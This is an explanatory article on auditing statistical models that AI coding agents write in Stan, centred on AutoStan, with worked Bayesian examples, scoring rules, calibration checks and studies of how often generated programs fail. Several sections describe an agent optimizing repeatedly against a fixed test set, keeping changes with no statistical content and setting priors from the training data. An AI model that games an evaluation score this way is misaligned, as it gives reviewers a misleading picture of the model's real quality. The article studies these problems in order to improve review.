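# Auditing AI-written statistical models: what readable code shows and where human review fails

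## Automated model-building and the claim that its code can be audited

Automated statistical modelling uses software to choose the form of a statistical model as well as to estimate its parameters. A statistician working by hand looks at the data, writes a model, fits it, finds where it fits badly and revises it. AI coding agents can now do all of this unattended. The agent writes the model as a short program, scores its predictions on data not used to fit it, and keeps each change that improves the score.

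*AutoStan* (Dürr, March 2026) describes one such system. Dürr argues that because the agent writes readable code, a human reviewer can always tell real statistical insight from a gain that comes from fitting chance patterns in the scoring data. If that is right, it matters well beyond this system, because people can let agents build models and check the results afterwards. Judging the claim takes a little Bayesian statistics, most of which can be explained with one small example.

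### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a dispatcher wants to predict how many minutes a courier needs for a trip of $x$ kilometres. A simple regression sets the time to

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \text{Normal}(0, 2)$$

where $\beta$ is the courier's unknown pace in minutes per kilometre and $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. Before seeing any trips, the dispatcher thinks the pace is about 3, give or take 1. That belief, written as a Normal(3, 1) distribution, is the prior. The likelihood is the probability density that the model gives to the observed trips, for each possible value of $\beta$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to a total of one. The result is the posterior, which is what the dispatcher should believe about the pace after seeing the data, provided the model is right.

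Suppose the courier covers 2 km in 8 minutes and 4 km in 18. The best-fitting straight line through zero has a slope of 4.4. Because all the distributions are normal, their precisions (one over the variance) add. The prior contributes 1 and the data contribute $(2^2 + 4^2)/2^2 = 5$, so the posterior has precision 6 and a standard deviation of about 0.41. Its mean is the precision-weighted average of the prior mean and the fitted slope, $(1 \times 3 + 5 \times 4.4)/6 \approx 4.17$. For a new trip of 3 km, the model predicts a normal distribution with mean 12.5 and variance $2^2 + 3^2/6 = 5.5$, which combines the noise with the remaining uncertainty about the pace.

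For most models, the posterior can't be calculated with such short arithmetic, so software draws a large sample of parameter values from it. The usual method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which a chain moves through the possible values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. A few thousand draws of $\beta$ then approximate the exact curve.

### What a Stan program contains

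A probabilistic program states a model of this kind in code that a computer can also fit. Stan is a widely used language for such programs, and it divides them into named blocks. The courier model, with lines added to score it on test trips, looks like this:

```
data {
  int<lower=0> N_train;
  int<lower=0> N_test;
  vector[N_train] km_train;
  vector[N_train] minutes_train;
  vector[N_test] km_test;
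  vector[N_test] minutes_test;
}
parameters {
  real pace;
}
model {
  pace ~ normal(3, 1);                            // prior
  minutes_train ~ normal(pace * km_train, 2);     // likelihood
}
generated quantities {
  vector[N_test] log_lik;
  for (n in 1:N_test)
    log_lik[n] = normal_lpdf(minutes_test[n] | pace * km_test[n], 2);
}
```

The data block declares the external inputs, and the parameters block declares the unknowns that the sampler explores. The model block holds the prior and the likelihood. The generated quantities block runs once after each posterior draw, and according to Stan's *Program Blocks*, nothing in it affects the sampled parameter values. Here it computes the log density of each test trip. Other blocks hold user-defined functions and transformed data and parameters.

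Every block is optional, so even an empty file is a valid Stan program, though the compiler issues a warning. Successful compilation is therefore a very weak test. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), a paper on probabilistic programs written by language models, calls the fact that a program runs and returns numbers a "false all-clear".

Stan's sampler reports its own diagnostics, and Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* explains the relevant ones. The sampler simulates motion over the posterior in steps of finite size. Where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size, the simulation becomes inaccurate and Stan records a divergence. The sampler misses such regions, which biases the estimates. R-hat compares the estimates within each chain with those across chains, and it exceeds 1 when the chains disagree. Stan's developers advise fully trusting the results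 only if R-hat is below 1.01. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would carry as much information as the correlated draws from the chains. For final results from four chains, the developers ask for an effective sample size of at least 400. In early exploration, they accept an R-hat below 1.1 and an effective sample size above 20.

Clean diagnostics are evidence that the sampler has computed the posterior of the model as written, but not that the model suits the data.

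### Held-out data and the log score

A flexible model can fit its training data closely and still predict new cases badly, so analysts divide their data. They estimate parameters on the training data, compare candidate models on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen model predicts cases that played no part in choosing it. Validation data and test data differ in how people use them. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), an essay on evaluation, defines a holdout as "a promise about unavailable information", meaning that nobody used the evidence for the final evaluation to choose the model, its features or its exclusions. If an agent checks a test set after every change to decide what to keep, that set is serving as a validation set.

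The score in AutoStan is the negative log predictive density, or NLPD:

$$\hat{p}_n = \frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_1) + \dots + p(y_n \mid \theta_S)}{S}, \qquad \text{NLPD} = -\frac{\log \hat{p}_1 + \dots + \log \hat{p}_N}{N}$$

The score is the negative average of $\log \hat{p}_n$ over the $N$ test observations, where $\hat{p}_n$ is the average density of observation $y_n$ under the $S$ posterior draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$. It measures the model's average surprisal on the test data in nats, and lower is better.

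Suppose the courier's test set has two more 3 km trips, one that took 14 minutes and one that took 12. The table compares the fitted model's forecast with two others that have the same mean of 12.5 minutes, one much too confident and one much too vague.

| Forecast | Variance | Surprise at 14 min | Surprise at 12 min | NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | 5.5 | 1.98 | 1.79 | 1.88 |
| Overconfident | 0.25 | 4.73 | 0.73 | 2.73 |
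| Vague | 100 | 3.23 | 3.22 | 3.23 |

The fitted model beats the overconfident forecast by 0.84 nats per trip, or 1.68 nats over the two trips. It therefore gave the pair of outcomes about 5.4 times the density that the overconfident forecast did ($e^{1.68} \approx 5.4$).

This is typical behaviour for a strictly proper scoring rule. In the definition of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a rule $S$ is strictly proper if, when outcomes really come from a distribution $Q$, the expected score satisfies $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$ for every forecast $P$, with equality only when $P = Q$. For the log score, the expected penalty for forecasting $P$ instead of $Q$ is

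$$S(P,Q) - S(Q,Q) = \int q(y) \log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,dy$$

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, link to this score. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. On average, then, neither false confidence nor false modesty pays. Dürr concludes that over- and under-confident predictions cannot game the NLPD and calls it "an ideal hands-off reward signal".

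That conclusion goes further than the theorem, whose guarantee is about the expected score and so applies to the long run. In the table, the overconfident forecast scores much better on the 12-minute trip, and a test set containing only that trip would have ranked it first. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the model with the best NLPD among several wrong models may not be the best under another rule. The definition also covers only genuine probability distributions, but the numbers AutoStan scores come from a line of code that the agent writes.

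### The AutoStan loop

AutoStan has few parts, and the main one is a command-line coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files and runs commands in a terminal. Dürr used Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model, but expects any modern agent of this kind to work. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which a coding agent improved a neural network's training script overnight against a single validation score, inspired the design.

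Dürr starts the agent with a short prompt that points it to a dataset and a 56-line instruction file, `program.md`. The instruction file covers Bayesian workflow and contains nothing specific to any dataset. A second, shorter file gives the column names, the data format and the command that runs the evaluation. For the simulated datasets, Dürr anonymized the variable names and withheld the process that generated the data.

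1. The agent reads the dataset description, the log of earlier attempts and the training data. It often computes summary statistics or looks for outliers without a prompt to do so.
2. It edits one file, `model.stan`. It may change the priors, the likelihood, the structure or anything else, so long as the generated quantities block outputs a vector called `log_lik` with one entry per test observation.
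3. It runs the evaluation script and attaches a note on what it changed and why. The script compiles the program, runs four chains (1,000 draws each for most datasets) and computes the NLPD from `log_lik`. It prints the score together with the sampler diagnostics and adds a record to the log.
4. The agent keeps the change or reverts it, and proposes the next one.
5. It stops after three consecutive attempts without improvement, or after 20 iterations including the baseline, and writes a report on the best model and the path to it.

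File permissions keep the test data from the agent, which can run the evaluation script but cannot read it or open the test file. But the Stan program receives the test outcomes when it runs, because it has to compute their log density. Dürr kept this arrangement in a follow-up tool, *stan-mcp-server* (oduerr, 2026, on GitHub), which includes a template whose generated quantities block evaluates each test outcome, much as the courier program does.

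The instructions leave the decision to keep or revert largely to the agent. In `program.md`, Dürr makes NLPD the only metric and sets no limit on R-hat or the number of divergences, and no minimum size for a gain. In the paper, Dürr nevertheless treats the diagnostics as a second, essential channel of feedback because they show how a model is broken, while the score shows only whether it improved.

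One run of the loop used real football results from the 2024/25 German Bundesliga season, with 207 matches for training and the 99 matches of the later matchdays for testing. The agent began with a Poisson model, a standard distribution for counts such as goals, and gave each team an attack strength and a defence strength. This model scored 1.5663. The agent then drew the teams' strengths from shared distributions, so that data on each team also informed the estimates for the others, and the score improved to 1.5465. A likelihood with extra spread in the goal counts worsened the score to 1.5557, so the agent reverted the change. Adding a separate home advantage for each team gave the best score, 1.5432, at iteration 9. The run ended after three subsequent failures.

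The agent also kept a non-centred parameterization, for a gain of 0.0002. This rewriting helps the sampler move and normally leaves the statistical model unchanged, so even a tidy run can contain an accepted "improvement" with no statistical content.

All six runs that Dürr reports stopped under the three-failures rule, after 4 to 15 scored models. The longest run, on simulated regression data with outliers, started with a straight line and ended with a mixture model. All the runs were done on a laptop, and each iteration took from a few seconds to about 50 minutes.

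### Earlier and parallel systems

The wish to automate this cycle and still give people something to read is older than language models. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, presented what later papers call the Automatic Statistician. It modelled time series with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions. A Gaussian process takes its character from its kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points vary together. The researchers supplied five base kernels (noise, constant, linear, smooth and periodic), along with rules for adding them, multiplying them and switching between them at a changepoint. A greedy search assembled these into larger expressions and scored each model $M$ on the data $D$ by

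$$\text{BIC}(M) = -2 \log p(D \mid M) + |M| \log n$$

where $|M|$ is the number of kernel parameters and $n$ the number of data points. A more complex model therefore had to earn its extra parameters through a better fit.

Each kernel came with a fixed English phrase, so the software could turn the winning expression into prose. It found eight components in solar irradiance data from 1610 to 2011. One was a constant that applied from 1643 until 1716, which matches a historical lull in sunspots, and another was a roughly periodic function with a period of 10.8 years. The generated report also warned that the cross-validated error hardly fell after the fifth component, and that the remaining terms might be short-term trends, noise or "artefacts of the model or search procedure". An AutoStan reviewer gets a warning like that only if the agent includes one in its closing report.

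Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, dropped the hand-built grammar. They had GPT-4 propose models as programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programming, and fitted them automatically. A language model acting as critic then received the programs, their scores and summaries of their predictions, and wrote criticism that guided the next round. The system matched the Automatic Statistician on six standard time series, and on open-ended problems it found programs that performed as well as those of human experts. But dropping the grammar also removed the plain description that followed from it in the Automatic Statistician, so a program's readability now depends on what the language model writes.

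Two systems from 2026 place the language model inside a more formal algorithm. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, which maintains a population of candidate programs. In each round, the language model rewrites some of them, and the algorithm weights every candidate by the likelihood of the observed data and resamples in favor of those with higher weights. The researchers prove that an idealized version converges on the correct posterior over models as the population grows, but the working version approximates the likelihoods and the proposals. The candidates can run to hundreds of lines of code, much longer than a typical Stan file.

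*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) calls on the language model only when the current candidate models predict badly, and picks each next experiment for its power to tell them apart. Murphy judges the result by how well it predicts held-out experiments and does not require it to recover one true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can predict much the same outcomes. A readable model with an excellent score may therefore still describe the wrong mechanism.

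All four systems guide their search with a score computed from the available data, such as BIC, cross-validation or the marginal likelihood, and each of these scores discourages needless complexity in some way. AutoStan uses only the held-out score, at every step of its search.

### The claim and the three questions inside it

In the paper's limitations section, Dürr acknowledges that repeated optimization against a fixed test set can lead to mild overfitting, names two runs where this seems to have happened, and suggests cross-validation and periodic rotation of the test set as remedies. Dürr also argues that because the Stan code is open to inspection, people who review it "can always verify whether a given improvement reflects genuine statistical insight" rather than adaptation to the test set, and that black-box methods lack this advantage.

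"Always" is a strong word, and the sentence runs together three questions that could have different answers.

Anyone who reads Stan can see that the courier program assumes a straight line through zero, the same noise on short trips as on long ones, and a pace near 3. They can then object to these assumptions. For example, a line through zero leaves out the time the courier presumably needs to park. Larger programs take more work to review, but their assumptions are also written in the code.

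The program contains some of the evidence a reviewer needs to judge whether the score is valid. The reviewer can check there that the `log_lik` lines compute the density of the same model that the model block fits, as they must. The rest of the evidence is in the evaluation script, the file permissions and the sampler's output.

Reading the code helps least with explaining why a change raised the score, because the code does not contain the test outcomes. Suppose an agent changes the variance of the courier forecast from 5.5 to 0.25. On a test set with only the 12-minute trip, this edit improves the NLPD by 1.07, but on the test set with both trips, the same edit makes it worse by 0.84. A reviewer who knows couriers may well object that nobody can predict a delivery to within half a minute. That objection would be sound, but it is a judgement about plausibility rather than the verification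 the paper promises.

Stan users raised related doubts when Dürr presented the work on their forum, in the thread *AutoStan*. Dürr described the paper as a rough write-up of an experiment and reported being "genuinely unsure what to make of it". A user named Aki, who uses Claude to write and edit Stan code but not in a fully automated way, was not surprised that it worked, given how many published Stan examples exist. Aki worried that full automation could lead to overfitting, and to a loss of explainability when the data provide too little information about a model's components. Aki recalled that both problems had been obvious in the Automatic Statistician years before. Aki also wanted to see the scores of the intermediate models and to choose some components in advance for testing, and warned that people still need to understand what agents produce, because agents "do make silly things,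 too".

Dürr replied that the log already records every intermediate score, and agreed that user-specified components were worth exploring. Dürr said the held-out NLPD might handle overfitting "to some degree", but conceded that explainability "is a harder problem". Dürr answered the remark about silly things by saying that with Stan one can at least understand what the agent is doing. These answers are more cautious than the paper. Understanding what an agent did is part of the question about assumptions, and a held-out score protects less against overfitting once the search has used it to select the winning model.

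Another user pointed out that the tasks were all fairly standard, and wanted to see real datasets with hidden structure that takes a good deal of reasoning to model sensibly. Dürr had already run into a similar problem with a football dataset stripped of its labels. Claude noticed 18 entities and whole numbers from 0 to 7, concluded that the sport was soccer, and went straight to the textbook model.

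## Reading the program and checking that it does what it says

For AutoStan's longest run, Dürr simulated 500 training points and 200 test points from a wavy curve with a slow upward trend, $f(x) = 2\sin(1.2x) + 0.3x$. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3 in most places and rises to 1.1 near $x = 3$. Dürr also moved about 6% of the training points, but none of the test points, up or down by 10 to 15 units. The agent received little more than the column names, `predictor` and `response`, and a line describing both as continuous.

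The agent started from a straight line with normal noise, which scored 2.1589. A single edit then replaced these with a cubic curve and a Student-t likelihood, whose heavy tails tolerate outliers, and the score fell to 1.3181. Later the agent swapped the cubic for sine and cosine terms, let the noise vary with $x$, and replaced the Student-t with a mixture of two normal distributions, one for ordinary points and one for outliers. The best model, at iteration 11, scored 1.2256.

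### What a reviewer can learn from the text

Dürr's paper gives this model as formulas. The Stan program below follows them, with priors added for illustration.

```
functions {
  real centre(real x, real a, real b, real c, real omega) {
    return a * sin(omega * x) + b * cos(omega * x) + c * x;
  }
  real spread(real x, vector s) {
    return exp(s[1] + s[2] * x + s[3] * x^2 + s[4] * x^3);
  }
  real log_density(real y, real m, real sd, real p_out) {
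    return log_mix(p_out, normal_lpdf(y | m, 10),
                          normal_lpdf(y | m, sd));
  }
}
data {
  int<lower=0> N_train;
  vector[N_train] predictor_train;
  vector[N_train] response_train;
  int<lower=0> N_test;
  vector[N_test] predictor_test;
  vector[N_test] response_test;
}
parameters {
  real a;
  real b;
  real c;
  real<lower=0> omega;
  vector[4] s;
  real<lower=0, upper=1> p_out;
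}
model {
  a ~ normal(0, 2);
  b ~ normal(0, 2);
  c ~ normal(0, 1);
  omega ~ normal(1, 0.5);
  s ~ normal(0, 0.5);
  p_out ~ beta(1, 9);
  for (n in 1:N_train)
    target += log_density(response_train[n],
                centre(predictor_train[n], a, b, c, omega),
                spread(predictor_train[n], s), p_out);
}
generated quantities {
  vector[N_test] log_lik;
  for (n in 1:N_test)
    log_lik[n] = log_density(response_test[n],
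                   centre(predictor_test[n], a, b, c, omega),
                   spread(predictor_test[n], s), p_out);
}
```

The function `centre` computes the curve. Its sine and cosine terms together can make a wave of any height and starting point, `omega` sets the frequency, and `c` adds the trend. The true curve has this form, with `a` = 2, `b` = 0, `c` = 0.3 and `omega` = 1.2.

The function `spread` sets the noise to the exponential of a cubic, which keeps it positive. But a cubic goes to infinity at one end and to minus infinity at the other, so beyond the data the noise grows without limit on one side and shrinks toward zero on the other. Where the noise is near zero, the model's predictions would be far too confident. A reviewer can raise this objection without having data or running the code.

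The function `log_density` takes more background to read. Each observation has a hidden label, ordinary or outlier, but Stan can't sample discrete unknowns, so the program adds the observation's densities under the two labels, weighted by the labels' probabilities. Stan's *Finite Mixtures* explains this technique. The built-in function `log_mix` does the sum on the log scale. With probability `p_out`, an observation comes from a normal distribution around the same curve with a standard deviation of 10.

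A model is identifiable if different parameter values always imply different distributions for the data. The bound on `omega` in the parameters block removes one way for this model to fail that condition. Flipping the signs of both `omega` and `a` leaves the curve unchanged, so without the bound two different sets of values would fit equally well.

The model block lists the priors and then adds each training point's log density to `target`, Stan's running total for the log posterior. All 500 points share one set of parameters (complete pooling). In a program for grouped data, the reviewer would look for a line such as `effect ~ normal(m, tau)`, which gives partial pooling, as in the football model.

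As in the courier program, only the generated quantities block uses the test responses, so they can't affect the fit. That block calls the same three functions as the model block, so the program scores the same model it fits. An agent may well write the formulas out twice instead, and then the reviewer has to compare the copies.

So the text alone settles the distribution families, the priors, the pooling, the fixed constant and where each column of data enters.

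### The constant 10

The program doesn't explain why the outlier scale is fixed at 10. Dürr's complete log of the run shows that the agent first estimated the scale, at iteration 8, and scored 1.2635. At iteration 9 it fixed the scale at 10, a value it got by inspecting the training data, and the score improved to 1.2325. At iteration 10 it estimated the scale again, under a lognormal prior. The score worsened to 1.3529 and R-hat rose to 1.52, far above the 1.01 that Stan's developers advise, so the agent went back to 10.

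Dürr attributes the failure to label switching. Nothing in a mixture model determines which component is for outliers, so the chains can settle on opposite assignments, which raises R-hat. In some chains, `p_out` is about 6% and the free scale is large, while in others `p_out` is about 94% and the free scale is small.

This explanation needs a small correction, because the two components in this model aren't fully interchangeable. One has noise that varies with $x$, and the other has a single constant scale. When components are interchangeable, swapping their labels leaves the density unchanged, and Stan's *Inferences supported by mixtures* concludes that the predictions remain sound. In a swapped chain here, the constant scale has to describe the ordinary points, whose noise varies. Such a chain holds a worse model, which would explain why the score got worse by 0.12 at iteration 10.

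A reviewer comparing the two programs would probably prefer the one from iteration 10 because it estimates a quantity that the other assumes, but it has a fault that appears only when someone runs it.

Fixing the constant is also a debatable repair. In the comments on *Mixtures*, a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman about debugging a similar model, a reader named Devin objected to changing models to help the sampler. A posterior with several peaks sometimes accurately describes what an analyst knows, and the remedy is then a different algorithm. Gelman replied that computational trouble makes analysts look harder at a model and notice prior information they had left out. That defence doesn't fit the 10 very well, because the agent got it from the training data. A lower bound of 5 on the outlier scale would be less restrictive, since it should rule out the swapped labels and still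 leave the scale uncertain.

Readers also can't tell from the program whether its assumptions hold for the test set. The model sets aside 6% of the probability for outliers, which is right for the training data but wrong for the test data. This lowers the model's score by about 0.06 nats on every clean test point ($-\log 0.94 \approx 0.06$). That is roughly three quarters of the 0.081-nat gap between the model's score and the oracle score, which is what the true generating process would get.

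### Same model, different text

Programs that look quite different can state the same model. These fragments show the two common ways to write a partially pooled group effect:

```
effect ~ normal(m, tau);      // centred

z ~ normal(0, 1);             // non-centred
effect = m + tau * z;
```

Multiplying a standard normal variable by `tau` and adding `m` gives a normal variable with mean `m` and standard deviation `tau`, so both versions define the same distribution. In the football run, the agent rewrote the model in the non-centred form and kept the change. In Dürr's simulated data with 20 groups, the centred and non-centred versions scored 1.4999 and 1.5014 on the smaller dataset, and 1.4036 and 1.4035 on the larger one. If the agent did not change the priors, those differences are noise from the sampler.

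Conversely, a tiny edit can change the model a great deal. *Calibration, Not Compilation* gives the example of Poisson and negative binomial likelihoods for counts, which differ by one token in the code. A Poisson distribution forces the variance to equal the mean, while a negative binomial lets it be larger. A reviewer who focuses on the longest edits will therefore sometimes miss a real change while studying a harmless rewrite.

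Different models can also predict almost equally well. At iteration 12 of the regression run, the agent replaced the cubic in `spread` with a sine-based formula and scored 1.2262, only 0.0006 worse than the best model. Over 200 test points, the difference is 0.12 nats, which means the test data were only about 1.13 times as likely under the cubic. But the two formulas disagree completely outside the range of the data, where the sine-based noise stays within bounds. A reader can see this from the code but not from the score, and someone who plans to predict beyond the data would have good reason to overrule the agent.

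### Priors that came from the data

Agents sometimes set priors after looking at the training data. In Dürr's example, an agent centres the prior for the outlier scale on the sizes of the outliers already observed. Dürr accepts that this "technically conflates prior and likelihood" but considers it tolerable when the goal is prediction. For analysts who want genuine inference, Dürr says such priors "can simply be replaced" with their own beliefs before a final run.

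In the courier example, suppose the dispatcher looks at the two trips first, sees a fitted slope of 4.4, and replaces `pace ~ normal(3, 1)` with `pace ~ normal(4.4, 0.45)`. The new line looks as ordinary as the old one, but the model now counts the same two trips twice. The posterior mean rises from 4.17 to 4.4, and the standard deviation falls from 0.41 to 0.32, which overstates the precision of the estimate.

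To replace data-informed priors, a reviewer must first identify them, and the Stan file doesn't record which ones they are. In the larger grouped dataset, the agent kept an edit that its log describes as "tighter data-informed priors". A reviewer with the log knows to look for them, but the final program shows only a list of normal distributions with plausible numbers.

The replacement can also break the model. The constant 10 is in effect an extreme data-informed prior with zero width. At iteration 10, the agent replaced it with a proper prior, and R-hat rose to 1.52. A thoughtful analyst might choose a better prior than the agent's lognormal, but would have to test it. Changing the prior also doesn't undo the structural choices the agent made after seeing the data, such as using a sine wave.

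Recording where each prior comes from would solve part of this. *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) presents a system that prompts the user for any missing priors before it writes code. It offers fixed values, standard weak priors, or priors based on published literature, and the user confirms the complete model.

### Simulating from the model

Several checks require little more than running the program on invented data. The simplest is a prior predictive check. The analyst draws parameter values from the priors, simulates data from them, and checks whether the results look possible. In the courier example, a prior on pace with a mean of 3 minutes per km and a standard deviation of 1 puts 95% of simulated 10 km trips between about 10 and 50 minutes, which is reasonable.

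The regression program does much worse. Its line `s ~ normal(0, 0.5)` looks cautious, but `spread` multiplies those coefficients by powers of $x$ and then exponentiates. At $x = 5$, the logarithm of the noise has a prior standard deviation of

$$0.5\sqrt{1 + 5^2 + 5^4 + 5^6} \approx 64.$$

A draw one standard deviation above the centre therefore gives noise of about $e^{64}$, a number with 28 digits. 500 observations can outweigh such a prior, but a dozen might not. Few readers would do this calculation while reading the code, but one plot of simulated data makes the problem obvious.

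A posterior predictive check does the same after fitting, with draws from the posterior, and compares the simulated data with the real data. On the regression model, a good check would look at the points far from the curve. All the real outliers moved by 10 to 15 units. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 puts only about 18% of its draws at that distance, and about 38% within 5 units of the curve. The model therefore predicts many mild outliers that the real data don't contain.

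An analyst can test the code by seeing whether it recovers known parameters. The analyst picks parameter values, simulates data from them, fits the program to the data and checks whether the estimates are close to the chosen values. In a comment on *Alchemize*, a blog post by a Stan developer who signs as Bob, Gelman describes this as the usual next step once a model looks reasonable and compiles.

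Gelman's *Mixtures* shows how simulated data can help locate an error. Gelman had adapted a mixture program from Stan's documentation by adding a regression term, `X*beta`, inside a loop over the data points. The program compiled and ran, but with about 1,000 points it took close to an hour and converged poorly. Gelman suspected the shape of the posterior and tried stronger priors, which didn't help. Gelman then returned to the documentation's program, fitted it to simulated data, and added one feature at a time until the problem reappeared with the regression term. `X*beta` holds the predictions for all the points, so the loop was comparing every observation with every prediction. Adding `[n]` to select the matching prediction fixed the error. The work took many hours, even though the program was only about 25 lines long and Gelman understood it well.

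A single recovery, successful or not, proves little. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that the true value should fall outside a 95% interval 5% of the time. Bayesian intervals are also guaranteed to have the right coverage only on average over the prior, not for any particular parameter value. The natural next step is to repeat the test many times, drawing the true values from the prior.

### Simulation-based calibration

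*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) turns that idea into a formal test, usually shortened to SBC:

1. Draw a parameter value $\theta^*$ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset $y$ from the model with that value.
3. Fit the program to $y$ and take $L$ independent posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than $\theta^*$. This count is the rank of the true value.
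5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the program and the sampler are correct, every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely. This is because steps 1 and 2 generate the pair $(\theta^*, y)$ from the model's joint distribution, so given $y$, the true value $\theta^*$ follows the same posterior distribution as the draws.

For the courier, suppose step 1 gives a pace of 3.6. Step 2 simulates a 2 km trip of 6.1 minutes and a 4 km trip of 15.9 minutes. The fitted slope is 3.79, and the posterior has a mean of 3.66 and a standard deviation of 0.41. Of 99 posterior draws, about 44 should fall below 3.6, so the rank is about 44.

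If the agent wrote the variance, 4, where Stan expects the standard deviation, 2, the posterior would be too wide, and the true pace would land near the middle of the draws too often. If it wrote 1, the posterior would be too narrow, and the true pace would often land at the edges. The table shows the results to expect from 1,000 repetitions.

| Noise value in the program | Posterior standard deviation | True pace in the lowest or highest tenth of ranks |
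|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.41 | 200 |
| 4 (too large) | 0.67 | about 95 |
| 1 (too small) | 0.22 | about 510 |

The test works here because the simulator used the right value and the program didn't. The algorithm for this procedure in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) takes the model used for simulation and the model used for fitting as separate inputs. If the agent also writes the simulator and makes the same mistake there, the ranks come out uniform and the test misses the error. The reviewer should therefore write the simulator, or at least derive it from a description of the model rather than from the agent's code.

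Earlier versions of the test could also never detect a missing likelihood. If the agent leaves the likelihood out of the courier program, the posterior is identical to the prior. The true pace also comes from the prior, so the ranks are perfectly uniform. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this gap and proposes also ranking quantities that depend on the data, above all the joint likelihood. The true pace usually gives the simulated trips a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior would, so its ranks by likelihood cluster near the top instead of being uniform, which reveals the omission.

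When the ranks aren't uniform, the reviewer still has to find out why. *Posterior SBC* (2025) lists three possible causes: a mistake in the model code, a mistake in the sampler's code, and a correctly coded sampler that is badly biased on this problem. Because a sampler can also do well on one posterior and badly on another, the paper proposes a version of SBC that tests calibration given the observed data instead of across the whole prior. That would help with the regression program, whose priors generate datasets with 28-digit noise that no sampler should have to handle.

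The main drawback of SBC is its computing time. The slowest fits in the regression run took about 50 minutes, and 100 of those would take the laptop three and a half days, though shorter chains would cut the time. SBC also never uses the real data, so it can't detect that a model is wrong for that data. AutoStan's baseline, a straight line with normal noise, would pass.

### Programs that run and encode the wrong model

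Two projects have automated parts of this work and report how often generated programs fail. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) used small open models, with up to 8 billion weights, to write PyMC programs for five standard datasets. Without any constraints, only 10–11% of the programs ran and produced posterior draws. Enforcing correct grammar raised this to 21%. RefineStat, which also checks each statement as the model writes it (for example, that the distribution exists and its parameters have valid names), reached 45–50%. These models are far weaker than the agent in AutoStan, so these rates are poor evidence of how often current agents fail.

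Kanda and colleagues give the example of `sigma=sigma**2`, which uses a variance where a standard deviation belongs. It passes all of RefineStat's checks on individual statements because the square is also positive. If the program estimates `sigma` from the data, the fit can compensate for the error. With a true noise level of 2, the estimate settles near 1.41, whose square is 2, and the predictions hardly change. Anyone who reads `sigma` as the noise level would be misled. The predictive score would not reveal the error, but a recovery test would catch it immediately.

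Once a program runs, RefineStat applies seven pass-or-fail tests. Six concern the sampler and the reliability of the predictive estimate, and the seventh checks only whether that estimate is finite. A program needs to pass five, so one that fails on both R-hat and divergences can still qualify. If it fails more than two, the system has the language model rewrite the likelihood or the priors.

The results on one simulated dataset of 11 counts show why convergence and fit need separate checks. An unconstrained program scored −21.61 on estimated log predictive density, where higher is better, but its R-hat of 4.13 shows that the sampler had not converged, so the score is unreliable. The programs that RefineStat accepted from the same language model had an R-hat of about 1.00 but averaged −152.30, while an expert's program scored −26.53. The accepted programs had therefore converged, but their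 models were poor. This loss in fit is very large, although Kanda and colleagues suggest that such losses are marginal.

Reading sometimes works better than any of these tests. Kanda and colleagues print three programs that RefineStat generated for the same data, which contain a year and two counts, `C` and `N`. The first predicts `C` from the year. The second predicts `C` with a formula that contains `C`, so it uses the answer to predict itself. The third predicts `N` instead, which is a different question. They present the programs as evidence that the system can explore new structures. A reviewer who searches for the word `observed` would see both problems within seconds. RefineStat includes no prior or posterior predictive checks, which Kanda and colleagues list as a limitation.

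AI4BayesCode uses a much stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.7, for a harder task. It writes a complete MCMC sampler in C++ from a description in ordinary language, assembling it from prebuilt parts. It compiles the code, then goes through 26 checks for errors that produce wrong answers without stopping the program. These include a wrongly parameterized distribution, a forgotten intercept, and a parameter that the log density never uses, which the sampler would silently draw from its prior. Finally, it runs the sampler on simulated data. The run must reach an R-hat below 1.05 and pass a posterior predictive check, which fails if at least two summaries, such as the mean and a quartile, fall outside their 90% intervals.

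To measure what the checks contribute, Zou and colleagues generated 80 samplers for 16 models without them, then applied the checks. Only 43 samplers passed the code checks, and 15 of those, about a third, failed when run, leaving 28 that passed both. For a Poisson regression with a Gaussian process, four of the five samplers passed the code checks but none passed when run. Some failures on the code checks may be harmless, though, because these checks also cover matters such as efficiency and comments that justify certain methods.

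With the checks on and up to five attempts per model, the system produced passing samplers for all 136 benchmark models. Zou and colleagues then compared the samplers with existing implementations on 100 simulated datasets per model and found close agreement in nearly every case. The comparison excluded three models that had no existing implementation.

Agreement with a reference doesn't guarantee accurate intervals. For a simple mixture of two normals, the generated sampler and the reference gave practically the same posterior, yet the 95% intervals from both contained the true values only 75% of the time. In a smaller trial with OpenAI's Codex, the sampler for the Poisson regression passed validation with an R-hat of 1.001 against the reference, but its 95% intervals contained the true values only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the reference.

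Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors can pass all the checks, and advise users to confirm important results in an established system such as Stan. They also say that poor diagnostics can come from a bug or from a model that the data barely identify, and that software can't yet reliably distinguish the two. AutoStan's R-hat of 1.52 came from a barely identified model, and recognizing this took knowledge of how mixtures behave.

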